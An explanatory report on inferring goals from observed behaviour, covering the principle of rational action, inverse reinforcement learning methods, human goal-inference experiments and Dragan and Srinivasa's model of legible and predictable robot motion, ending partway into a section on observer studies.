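# Inverse Reward Design and the Inference of Goals from Observed Behaviour

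## How an observer gets from actions to goals (1995 to 2009)

Goal inference is the problem of working out what an agent wants by observing what it does. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing, and psychologists have found the beginnings of the ability in infants. Computer scientists took up the problem because a machine that can infer goals could learn a job by watching someone do it, or could help a person without waiting for instructions. The subject also includes how agents behave when they know they are being watched, since they may act differently to make their goals plain or to hide them.

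A person watches someone else reach for one of two cups on a table, a red one on the left and a blue one on the right. The hand starts at the middle of the table and moves towards the space between the cups, then bends left. The watcher can tell that the red cup is the target well before the fingers close. This skill is useful because it works before the action is finished. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) describes two people clearing a dinner table. As one reaches for the empty water bottle, the other anticipates this and goes for the plate beside it.

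The actor is the agent whose behaviour somebody watches and interprets, here the person whose hand moves. The observer is whoever infers the actor's goal from that behaviour. Either may be a person or a machine. A person can watch a robot's arm, and a program can study the routes of taxi drivers. An actor benefits from informing a cooperative observer, like the partner at the dinner table. An adversarial observer would use knowledge of the goal against the actor. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) mentions a poker program that learns from a human opponent's play how that opponent values money or certain hands, and then plays better against them.

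### The principle of rational action

To infer a goal from a movement, an observer needs some idea of how goals produce movements. In the 1990s, the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that observers expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient means the situation allows. They called this the principle of rational action. If the hand bends left with nothing in its way, the blue cup is less likely to be the goal, because a person who wanted it would have had no reason to bend.

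Gergely and Csibra, with Nádasdy and Biró, published the experiment behind the principle in 1995 as *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. One group of infants watched a screen on which a small circle approached a large one, jumped over a block between them, and came to rest beside the large circle. They saw this repeatedly until their attention flagged. Then the experimenters removed the block and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight across. Infants who had merely memorised the movement should have found the straight path more interesting, because the jump was familiar. Instead, they looked longer at the jump, which psychologists read as a sign of surprise. A second group, which had first seen the jump with the block out of the way, so that jumping served no purpose, showed no such difference.

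Looking time is an indirect measure, and it cannot show how finely an infant weighs one goal against another. Later studies extended the finding. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports that infants given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal could work out the likely third. Gergely and his colleagues concluded that an infant needs no notion of beliefs or thoughts to do this, only a link between a situation, a goal and an efficient action. This account is easy to express mathematically because it has so few parts.

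### Choices as a Markov decision process

The mathematics for going from goals to actions already existed. A Markov decision process describes a situation in which an agent makes a series of choices. It lists the states the situation can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function gives each state or course of action a number that measures how good it is. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run, usually with a discount factor, γ, that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

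The table with the cups can be reduced to a row of five squares, with the red cup on square 1 at the left end and the blue cup on square 5 at the right. The state is the square beneath the hand, which starts on square 3, and the two actions are a step left and a step right. Each step brings a reward of −1 until the hand reaches the cup that the person wants, and rewards are not discounted. For someone who wants the red cup, the optimal policy is to step left everywhere, which gives a total reward of −2 from the start. If that person first steps right and then turns round, the total is −4.

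Planning derives a policy from a reward function. An observer does the reverse, inferring the reward function from the policy or, more often, from a few of the actions it produces.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the reward that fits everything

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy from rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell set out in 1998, is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. As Ramachandran and Amir relay the definition, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of its sensory inputs, along with a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the problem for Markov decision processes. In their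 work, the observer is a program, and the actor is an expert at some task or a natural system such as an animal. They assumed that the actor's behaviour is optimal.

A program could also copy the expert's actions, but copying can fail when the situation changes. If somebody swaps the two cups, a program that has learned "step left" goes to the wrong one, while a program that has learned "get to the red cup" can plan a new route.

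For processes with finitely many states, Ng and Russell proved exactly which reward functions are compatible with a policy. Jordan Alexander sets out their result in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Write R for the list of rewards, one for each state. Label the actions so that the actor's choice in every state is a₁, and write P with a subscript for the table of transition probabilities under an action. I is the identity matrix. The actor's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

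(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every entry. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to an actor who keeps to the policy. The first bracket compares the value that the actor can expect after taking a₁ with the value after taking a instead. So the condition amounts to this: no single departure from the policy would pay.

If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero whatever the actor does, and the condition holds. An actor who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Many other rewards can also fit the same behaviour. A hand that steps left might belong to someone who badly wants the red cup, only mildly wants it, or is keeping away from the blue one. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and later researchers proved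 formal results about it.

Their remedy was a pair of tie-breaking rules. The first prefers a reward function under which the actor's choice beats the next-best action by a wide margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards so that the margin can't be inflated at will. The second prefers small rewards that sit in only a few states. With both rules, the search becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, and the zero reward scores nothing on the first rule. These preferences are reasonable, but they come from the observer, and watching the actor provides no evidence for them. The method also assumes that the actor behaves optimally, a weakness Ng and Russell acknowledged. Real people make mistakes, and a single mistake can rule out every reward function except useless ones such as zero.

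### Actors who make mistakes

The next models replaced the perfect actor with a fallible one. Noisy rationality is the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes are possible. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that an actor can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. The probability of the action is then

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

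where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state. The number β is the rationality parameter. The larger it is, the more reliably the actor picks the better option.

At the start in the row of five squares, the person can step left or right. If they want the red cup, stepping left has a Q of −2 and stepping right a Q of −4. They step left with a probability of 73 per cent if β is 0.5, and 98 per cent if β is 2. The observer uses these probabilities to infer the goal with Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal after an action is proportional to the probability of the action given that goal, multiplied by the goal's prior probability (its probability before the action). The table shows how one step left changes the beliefs of an observer who began undecided, and of one who knew that this person takes the red cup only one time in ten.

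| β | Chance of a step left if the actor wants red | Belief in red after one step left, starting from 50% | Belief in red after one step left, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 98% | 98% | 86% |

After seeing this habitual blue-cup drinker make the same movement, one observer still thinks blue is more likely and another is nearly sure of red, only because they differ in how careful they assume the actor is, which β represents. At β = 0, the actor chooses at random and the observer learns nothing. As β grows without limit, one step to the right would permanently rule out the red cup. An observer who sets β too high will mistake slips for intentions.

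Under noisy rationality, steady behaviour also counts against the zero reward, without ruling it out. An actor who cares about nothing is equally likely to step left or right, so the probability of two steps left in a row is only 25 per cent. For an actor who wants the red cup, with β at 2, the probability is 96 per cent.

Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to whole reward functions. Again a program observes an expert. They assumed that the expert is trying to maximise reward, as opposed to exploring, and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. Each observed step is then a separate piece of evidence and the probabilities multiply, which gives

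P(R | observed steps) ∝ exp(α Σ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) × P(R).

Ramachandran and Amir's α has the same role as β and measures how much confidence the observer has in the expert. P(R) is the prior over reward functions. Their method gives a probability for every candidate reward function, whereas Ng and Russell's returned only one function. Ramachandran and Amir motivated the change with a small process in which a high reward in any one of three states would explain the same policy, so an observer who had to name one reward function could only guess.

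A machine that must act while the reward function is still uncertain can follow the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy has the smallest expected loss. Their proof uses the fact that, under any fixed policy, the long-run value of a state is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging that value over the possible reward functions gives the same result as computing it from their mean.

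Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, when the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior, one on which most rewards lie close to zero. Its tie-breaking rule was therefore an implicit assumption about the actor. Stating that assumption as a prior lets an observer replace it with a better one. For an adventure game, for example, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior on which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards.

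Their main test used randomly generated processes of 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect expert, one that had stopped learning a little early and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and its policies lost less reward. Both experts were programs whose reward functions the researchers knew, so they could measure the errors. The test did not show how well the assumption describes people.

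### From single actions to whole trajectories

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used a program as the observer and 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh as the actors. They described each route by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assumed that its reward was a weighted sum of these, θ·f, where f is the list of feature counts and θ is the list of unknown weights.

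Suppose the program knows the average feature counts of the routes that drivers took. Many different probability distributions over routes would reproduce those averages, and most of them favour some routes for no reason that the data support. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is the choice that assumes least beyond the averages themselves. The form of the answer follows in a line or two of calculus. Maximise the entropy −Σ P log P, subject to the constraint that the expected feature counts match the observed ones, and let θ be the multipliers on that constraint. The solution has log P equal to θ·f plus a constant, and therefore

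P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7. No separate rationality parameter appears, because larger weights do the same work: they stand for an actor with strong preferences and for a careful one alike. To find the weights, the program raises or lowers each until the routes it expects have the same average features as the routes it has seen.

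For a single choice between two options, this is the same as noisy rationality, but the two differ when choices come in sequence. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths from A to B, where path 3 splits off at once and paths 1 and 2 share their first stretch. A model that assigns probabilities action by action, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, splits its probability evenly at the first fork, so path 3 gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 each. For the return trip from B to A, it gives different probabilities to the same paths. The trajectory model gives each path a third in both directions. In the action-by-action model, the best route overall may not even be the most probable one.

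They used the taxi data to measure how much this matters. The drivers' GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. The program learned from a fifth of the usable trips and then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from its start and end points. Its most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8 per cent of the distance. The better of two action-by-action variants reached 77.7 per cent, and a model that chose the fastest route reached 72.4. So most of the gain over the fastest-route model came from learning the drivers' preferences, and about one point came from treating trajectories as wholes. The advantage of treating them as wholes was larger when the models were compared by the probability they gave to the routes the drivers really took.

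The same method also infers a driver's destination. For each possible destination, the program sums exp(reward) over all routes there from the car's current position, then divides by the same sum over all routes from its starting point. Multiplying this ratio by the destination's prior probability gives its current probability. The ratio is low if the driver's route so far would be an inefficient way to reach that destination. In one example with five candidate destinations, a car's westward route made the three in the east very unlikely. The probabilities of the other two depended mainly on how often drivers went to each.

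### Testing the model on human observers

Ziebart and colleagues used noisy rationality as a hypothesis about actors, namely that drivers take better routes exponentially more often. Baker and colleagues applied it to observers, asking whether people who watch an actor judge its goal as though they assume the actor is noisily rational. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already shown that such a model accounts, in broad outline, for several inferences that infants make. The 2009 experiments quantified adults' judgements.

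In the first experiment, 16 people from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology watched a small circle move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. The researchers told them that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap, extended up from the bottom edge of the maze. Each clip stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 clips, the researchers compared these ratings with probabilities calculated using Bayes' rule, assuming an actor that prefers shorter paths and usually, but not always, chooses the best move.

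The gap in the wall showed most clearly that participants weighed what the alien did against what it could have done, as the principle of rational action requires. When the wall was solid, an alien that went around it could have been heading for A or B, and participants rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, participants who saw the same path rated B lower, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

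Baker and colleagues also wanted to know what people take a goal to be, so they compared three versions of the model and a simple rival:

- M1 has a single goal that never changes, so that every detour is a mistake.
- M2 lets the goal change along the way, with a small probability after each step.
- M3 allows a stop on the way to the final goal.
- H, a rule of thumb, ignores the path and picks whatever the actor last moved towards.

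In the second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path first and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete journeys and predicted which route the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Experiment | M1: fixed goal | M2: changing goal | M3: goal with a stop | H: last movement |
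|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which goal is it now? | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. Which goal was it then? | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. Which route comes next? | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The best figure in each row is very high for a psychological model. The comparison with H in the first experiment needs some caution, however, because H looks at only one step and still did almost as well as full inverse planning. On most clips the alien's goal was clear and all four models agreed. The evidence against H comes from a few clips in which the latest steps fitted A and B equally well but the whole path did not. After the alien took a detour round a wall with a gap in it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while H rated them equally likely. The third experiment separates the models far more clearly. When several journeys from different starting points all passed through the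 same out-of-the-way square, people concluded that the alien meant to go there and expected it to do so again. M1 could not represent such a plan, and M2 and H, which Baker and colleagues had to extend for the task, treated each detour as a separate change of goal.

No single model of goals matched people's judgments best in every experiment, and the researchers fitted the parameters separately each time. M2 matched people best with β at 2 in the first experiment and at 0.5 in the second. A critic could object that a family of models this flexible will always contain one that fits. Baker and colleagues partly answered this by calculating how probable each model made the aliens' paths, without using the participants' judgments. In every experiment, the model that best explained the paths also best matched those judgments. The participants may have been picking the kind of goal that suited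 what they saw.

The experiments covered a narrow setting. Participants knew from the start that the circle was an agent, and in the first two experiments they also knew where its possible goals were. Baker and colleagues modelled the agent as knowing the whole maze and having no false beliefs. They added that people's idea of how others act may be simpler than how others really act. The results are therefore good evidence that observers expect noisy rationality, at least in mazes, but they give much less support for basing a program on the assumption that the people it observes are noisily rational.

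### An actor with no audience

In all of these models, the probability of an action depends on the actor's surroundings and goals, but not on the observer. The circle jumps because a block is in the way, and the driver takes a road because it is quick. Leaving out the observer is probably harmless for taxi drivers whose positions a GPS device happens to record. It is a worse assumption for a poker player, who has good reason to play a few hands in a way that misleads a program studying their play.

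It also fails when the actor and observer are cooperating. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, point out that a person working beside a robot is always watching and interpreting its motion, although most robot motion serves only to complete the task. Similarly, a partner waiting to take the other cup watches the hand reaching for the red one. A wide swing to the left would take a little more effort but show the partner sooner which cup the hand is reaching for. Under noisy rationality, an actor could make that swing only by mistake.

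## Dragan and Srinivasa's model of predictable and legible motion (2013 to 2014)

Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, then both at Carnegie Mellon University, built a model in which a robot takes its observer into account when it reaches for one of several objects. The cooperative observer is a person who works beside the robot and wants to know early which object it will take.

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Earlier work had often described legibility as an effect of predictability, on the reasoning that people will understand what a robot is doing if it moves as they expect.

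### Two inferences in opposite directions

The distinction rests on one that Csibra and Gergely had drawn in psychology between inferring a goal from an action and inferring an action from a goal. Someone who sees a person pour beans into a grinder infers that the person wants coffee, while someone who already knows that the person wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Legible motion makes the goal easy to infer, and predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.

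If there is only one object on the table, a direct reach is both predictable and legible, because anyone would expect it and it can have only one goal. If two objects stand close together, a direct reach for one looks almost the same as a direct reach for the other for much of its length. The movement is still what an observer who knows the goal would expect, but an observer who doesn't know it has to wait to tell which object the robot is reaching for. The robot could make its goal clear sooner by bending its path away from the wrong object, but the movement would then be less predictable.

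Dragan and Srinivasa compare legible and predictable motion to handwriting. People write legibly, forming their letters with some effort, when they want others to read their writing. In a diary they fall back on their usual scrawl, which is predictable because friends who opened the diary would expect to find it.

### Cost and predictability

The model represents the observer's expectations as a cost function, C, which assigns a number to every trajectory ξ (a path together with its timing). The more efficient the observer considers a trajectory, the lower its C, regardless of how much energy the robot's motors actually use. Under the principle of rational action, an observer who knows the goal expects the trajectory with the lowest C.

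Dragan and Srinivasa's usual example is

C[ξ] = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt,

where ξ′ is the velocity. For a movement of fixed duration, a straight line at constant speed has the lowest cost, because any bend or change of pace forces the robot to go faster somewhere.

A person would not be astonished by a trajectory that differed slightly from the best one. Dragan therefore assumes that the observer expects only a certain average cost. The maximum-entropy argument that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes then makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to exp(−λC[ξ]), where λ is a constant. Folding λ into C leaves the score

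Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ]),

which lies between 0 and 1. Doubling every cost, like raising β, describes an observer who expects a more careful robot.

### From part of a path to a goal

For legibility, the observer has to reason from an unfinished movement. The robot has gone from its start, S, to its present position, Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G).

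The prior, P(G), is the same for every goal unless the observer knows something about the task or the robot's abilities. The other factor is the share of all trajectories from S to G, counted by their probability, that begin with the path so far. Cost adds up along a trajectory, so the probabilities of its parts multiply, and the share is

exp(−C[path so far]) × Σ exp(−C[Q to G]) / Σ exp(−C[S to G]).

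Each sum (strictly an integral) runs over all trajectories between the two points. Ziebart and colleagues used equivalent sums to infer a driver's destination. A computer can sum over the routes on a road map, but an arm with seven joints has too many possible trajectories to sum over.

Dragan and Srinivasa estimate the sums with Laplace's method, which uses the fact that the cheapest trajectory and its close neighbours contribute most. Around the cheapest trajectory, C is shaped like the bottom of a bowl. Its slope there is zero, and it rises roughly with the square of the distance from the bottom. Summing exp(−C) over such a bowl is a Gaussian integral with a standard solution: exp(−C) at the bottom, multiplied by a factor that depends on how steep the sides are. When C is quadratic, as the squared-speed cost is, the steepness does not depend on the goal and the factor drops out. With V_G(Q)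 for the cost of the cheapest trajectory from Q to G, the result is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The numerator contains the total cost of reaching G by way of the path so far, assuming the robot takes the best route from its current position. The denominator contains the cost of the best trajectory from the start. A goal becomes improbable when the first cost is much higher than the second.

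The legibility score is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The usual weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. It is highest at the start and falls to zero at the end, which is reasonable because by then the hand has reached the object and observers can see which one it is. A weight that falls more steeply shifts the informative part of the movement earlier. In the extreme case, the robot would signal its goal at the start and then move normally.

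### An example with two objects

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), its target is at (3, 4), and another object is at (−3, 4). Both objects are 5 units from the start, and the observer initially considers them equally likely to be the target. C is the length of the path. Path length is not quadratic, so Laplace's method is less accurate here, but roboticists often use it. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) both combine it with the weight T − t.

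If the hand moves one unit straight towards its goal, it comes to (0.6, 0.8), which is 4 units from the true goal and about 4.82 from the other. Reaching the true goal this way takes 1 + 4 = 5 units, no more than necessary, so its fraction in the formula is exp(0) = 1. Reaching the other goal would take 5.82 units, 0.82 more than necessary, so its fraction is exp(−0.82), or about 0.44. The true goal therefore has a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.44), about 0.69.

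If the hand moves one unit sideways instead, to (1, 0), it is 4.47 units from the true goal and 5.66 from the other. The fractions are exp(−0.47) = 0.62 and exp(−1.66) = 0.19, and the probability of the true goal is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.19), about 0.77. But even if the hand then goes straight to its goal, the whole path grows from 5 to about 5.47 units, and its predictability score falls by 38 per cent.

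In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) extend the score to hostile observers and to observers who see only part of the path. They point out that a path can raise the probability of the true goal either by fitting that goal better or by fitting the other goals worse. In this example, the whole gain comes from fitting the other goal worse. Compared with the direct step, the sideways step lowers the fit to the true goal from 1 to 0.62, but it lowers the fit to the other goal by a larger proportion, from 0.44 to 0.19.

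Over the whole movement, at constant speed, the direct path has a legibility score of 0.770 and the path through (1, 0) scores 0.809. The difference is modest because the observer is more than 90 per cent sure of the goal by the halfway point on both paths. It would matter more to a person who has to start moving in the first second.

How much a robot needs to bend its path depends on the scene. An observer has more trouble telling which object the robot is reaching for when the objects are closer together or closer to the hand. If both objects in the example were half as far away, in the same directions, the first fifth of a direct reach would raise the probability of the true goal only to 0.60 instead of 0.69, because the wrong object would still be a short reach away.

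### How exaggeration emerges

The legibility score evaluates an existing path. Later in 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* used it to produce new ones. Their program starts with the predictable trajectory, stored as a row of waypoints. For each waypoint, it calculates the direction in which a small shift would raise the score fastest. It then moves the waypoints slightly in those directions and repeats the calculation, a procedure called gradient ascent. A smoothing rule passes part of each shift on to neighbouring waypoints, so the path bends gradually.

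Dragan interprets the gradient formula in her thesis. Each waypoint moves in the direction that brings it closer, in cost, to the true goal, and away from the direction that would bring it closer to any other goal. The size of the push depends on f(t) and on how much probability the other goals still have, so it is strong at the beginning, when the observer is undecided, and fades once the true goal is clear. When a robot reaches for the right-hand object of two, its hand swings out to the right and then curves in.

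Animators at Disney made exaggeration one of their twelve principles of animation, and some earlier roboticists had programmed such principles into their robots' movements by hand. Dragan and Srinivasa's program produces exaggerated motion without being instructed to. It swings the robot's hand outwards because the probability an observer would assign to the wrong object falls fastest in that direction.

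The swing also does not serve to avoid obstacles. Dragan and Srinivasa placed an obstacle in the scene and used a cost function that also penalised closeness to obstacles. The path optimised for legibility still ran closer to the obstacle than the predictable path did, because passing there helped to distinguish the two goals.

With three objects in a row, a robot whose goal is the middle one gains nothing from exaggerating its motion. A third object can be added to the example at (0, 5), directly ahead and also 5 units away. If it is the true goal, moving one unit straight ahead gives it a probability of 0.39 and each of the others 0.31. Moving one unit to the right instead lowers its probability to 0.29 and raises the right-hand object's to 0.54. A step to the left would do the same for the left-hand object. Any move away from one neighbour is a move towards the other, so the most legible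 path is the predictable one, and the observer has to wait for more of the motion to identify the goal.

Gradient ascent also depends on its starting path, because the score can have several peaks and the program climbs the nearest one. The predictable trajectory is a natural place to start, but it does not guarantee the best result.

### Why the robot needs a limit

Dragan and Srinivasa found that in some scenes their program never settled on a path. It kept bending the path further and raising the score long after the movement had stopped looking sensible.

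This follows from the formula for the probability of a goal. The cost of the path so far appears in the fraction for every goal, so it cancels, leaving only a comparison of how much nearer the hand has come to each goal. A huge detour carries no penalty as long as it takes the hand further from the wrong goal than from the right one. For two goals and the squared-speed cost, Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the gradient at each waypoint always points in the direction from the wrong goal to the right one and is never zero at any finite distance, so the program can keep exaggerating the path without limit.

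The table uses the two-object example again, with the hand moving further sideways before it turns towards its goal. The last column adds a possibility that the model omits, that the robot is faulty or has a goal other than the two objects. This explanation has a constant weight of 0.05, about the same as a goal that the robot is approaching with 3 units of wasted travel.

| First move | Length of whole path | Probability of true goal, if only the two goals are possible | Probability of true goal, if a fault is also possible |
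|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit straight towards the goal | 5.00 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 1 unit sideways | 5.47 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 2 units sideways | 6.12 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 5 units sideways | 9.47 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 10 units sideways | 18.06 | 0.996 | less than 0.001 |

An observer who considers only the two goals becomes more certain as the detour gets larger. An observer who also considers a fault possible becomes more confident at first and then less so, because a fault explains a large detour as well as it explains any other motion. Dragan and Srinivasa expected people to behave like the second observer, and their experiments with volunteers largely supported this.

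Their remedy was to cap the cost. The program may raise the legibility score only as far as it can while keeping

C[ξ] ≤ C_max.

They write the cap as β, which this report already uses for the rationality parameter. They call the set of trajectories under the cap a trust region because it is where they trust the model of the observer. The program takes a step as before if the path stays under the cap. If the step would break the cap, the program removes the part of the step that would raise C, and the path slides along the boundary. This has the same effect as subtracting a multiple of the cost from the legibility score.

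With a cap of 6 units in the example, the hand can go at most 1.83 units sideways before it has to head for the goal, which brings the probability of the true goal to 0.89. With a cap of 5, it can only go straight. In her thesis, Dragan explains that the cap indirectly limits the probability of the "something else" explanation, which can grow large only when the path is inefficient. But the model still doesn't include that explanation. *Generating Legible Motion* concedes that the trust region keeps the robot away from movements for which the model fails but doesn't fix the model for those movements.

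### What the designer has to supply

To apply this model to a robot, a designer needs a cost function that matches the observer's expectations. Observers probably expect a dot moving across a screen to follow a straight line, but their expectations of a robot arm are harder to guess. Dragan and Srinivasa applied the squared-speed cost to the angles of an arm's seven joints and got a plausible outward swing, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. A straight line in joint angles can look nothing like a straight reach, especially on a robot that is not shaped like a person. Their experiments also suggested that people differ in what they expect from the same robot.

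They propose several ways to find C. If people expect the robot to move as a human would, studies of human movement or the practice of animators can supply an approximation. Otherwise the observer could demonstrate the expected movements and the robot could infer a cost function from them. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the roles exchanged, since the robot now watches the person to learn how the person thinks a robot should move. This was hard to do for arms with many joints, and it has the usual problem that many cost functions fit the same demonstrations. A robot might also get people used to its own way of moving, although Dragan and Srinivasa found that this helped only up to a point. *SLOT-V* (2022) objects more generally that roboticists had been writing their models of the observer by hand, and proposes learning the model from data.

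Even when C is known, the program must compute V_G, the cost of the best trajectory to each possible goal, from every point on the path. A simple formula gives V_G for the squared-speed cost, and the optimisation runs in real time even for the seven-joint arm. The formula no longer works when there are obstacles, because finding the best way round them is a planning problem that the program must solve again for every goal. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten ways of scoring legibility in *A new approach to evaluating legibility* and rated Dragan's as requiring a lot of computation.

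Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a poor approximation of V_G may be good enough. The probabilities depend only on how the goals compare, so an error that affects all of them equally cancels out. A program might ignore components of the cost, such as the elbow's motion, and still rank the goals correctly. They offer this as a direction for research and do not say which components are safe to ignore.

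The designer still has to choose the cap. If it is too low, the robot's goal stays ambiguous, and if it is too high, the motion confuses people. Dragan and Srinivasa could find a good value for one simple scene by testing several on volunteers, but this is impractical for a robot that often works in new scenes. They suggest learning the cap for each user or deriving it from the scene, with a higher cap where the predictable path has a low legibility score.

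### Adjustable expressiveness

A cap is one way to set how expressive a movement should be. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) let the user adjust expressiveness with a number. They used a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from examples and can then create new examples from pure noise, to generate paths for a robot's hand. The model takes the start, the goal and a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means the most legible path, 0 a predictable one and −1 the most ambiguous.

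To train it, Shi and colleagues needed many paths with a legibility score for each. They began with Dragan's formula but considered the probability of a goal given a partial path impractical to obtain directly. They replaced it with what they call an information potential field, which assigns a probability to each goal from the hand's current position alone. They modelled positions as normally distributed around each goal, so a goal is more probable the closer the hand is to it. The potential is the negative logarithm of the true goal's probability. A path's score is the negative of the weighted sum of these potentials, with early positions again given more weight.

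This shortcut makes the score quick to compute, but it omits a correction from the original model. Dragan and Srinivasa divided by exp(−V_G(S)) to allow for some goals being closer to the start than others. Without that correction, a nearby object looks like the probable goal before the hand has moved. The field also shares the weakness that led to the trust region, because the true goal's probability keeps rising however far the hand moves away from the wrong goal.

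In practice, the training paths make such excesses unlikely. Shi and colleagues generated smooth curves between the start and the goal, kept the points that control their shape within bounds, and made sure the curves strayed from the straight line in many different places. They ranked the curves for each set of objects by score and converted the ranks to the scale from −1 to 1. From these curves, one network learned to draw a path for a requested value, and another learned to turn the path into actions for the robot.

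Zero on this scale is the middle of a ranking of paths by legibility, and the ranking does not use the cost C. Shi and colleagues call the paths at zero predictable, but that label matches Dragan and Srinivasa's definition only if the direct path falls in the middle of the ranking, with as many paths curving towards the wrong object as away from it.

They tested the method in a simulation where a robot reaches for one of two blocks. At the setting of 1, it performed about as well as Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method that produces only highly legible paths. One measure was how far the hand keeps from the wrong block, with extra weight on the early part of the movement. For one of the blocks in the three-dimensional version, the method scored 3.88 on this measure, Legibility Diffuser scored 3.85, and an ordinary diffusion model scored 3.05. As the researchers raised the setting from −1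 to 1, the paths changed smoothly from ambiguous to legible, and the robot still reached the right block every time.

Someone still has to choose the setting, and Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), at the same Paris institute, automated a simpler version of that choice in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. Their program draws an ellipse around the region between the hand and its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the program generates an expressive path, and otherwise an efficient one. They scored the results, giving more weight to keeping away from the wrong object when the objects are close together and more to efficiency when they are far apart. The table shows the average scores for reaching towards blocks in simulation.

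| Method | Ambiguous scenes | Unambiguous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The method loses a little clarity in ambiguous scenes but avoids pointless detours in others. It also ran on a real robot arm, but neither Paris team had yet shown its paths to human observers. Their scores measure the geometry of the paths, so a hand that stays well away from the wrong block may score well and still confuse the person watching it.

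## What people inferred from legible robots (2013 to 2026)

### A dot, a robot and a human arm

Dragan and Srinivasa first tested their model with videos in which an actor reached for one of two objects that stood close together. The actor was a dot on a screen, the two-armed robot HERB or a human arm. For each actor, they prepared one movement with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score. They gave HERB's two reaches the same timing, elbow position and finger movements, and cropped out the human's head so that observers could not guess the goal from gaze. They recruited 432 observers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

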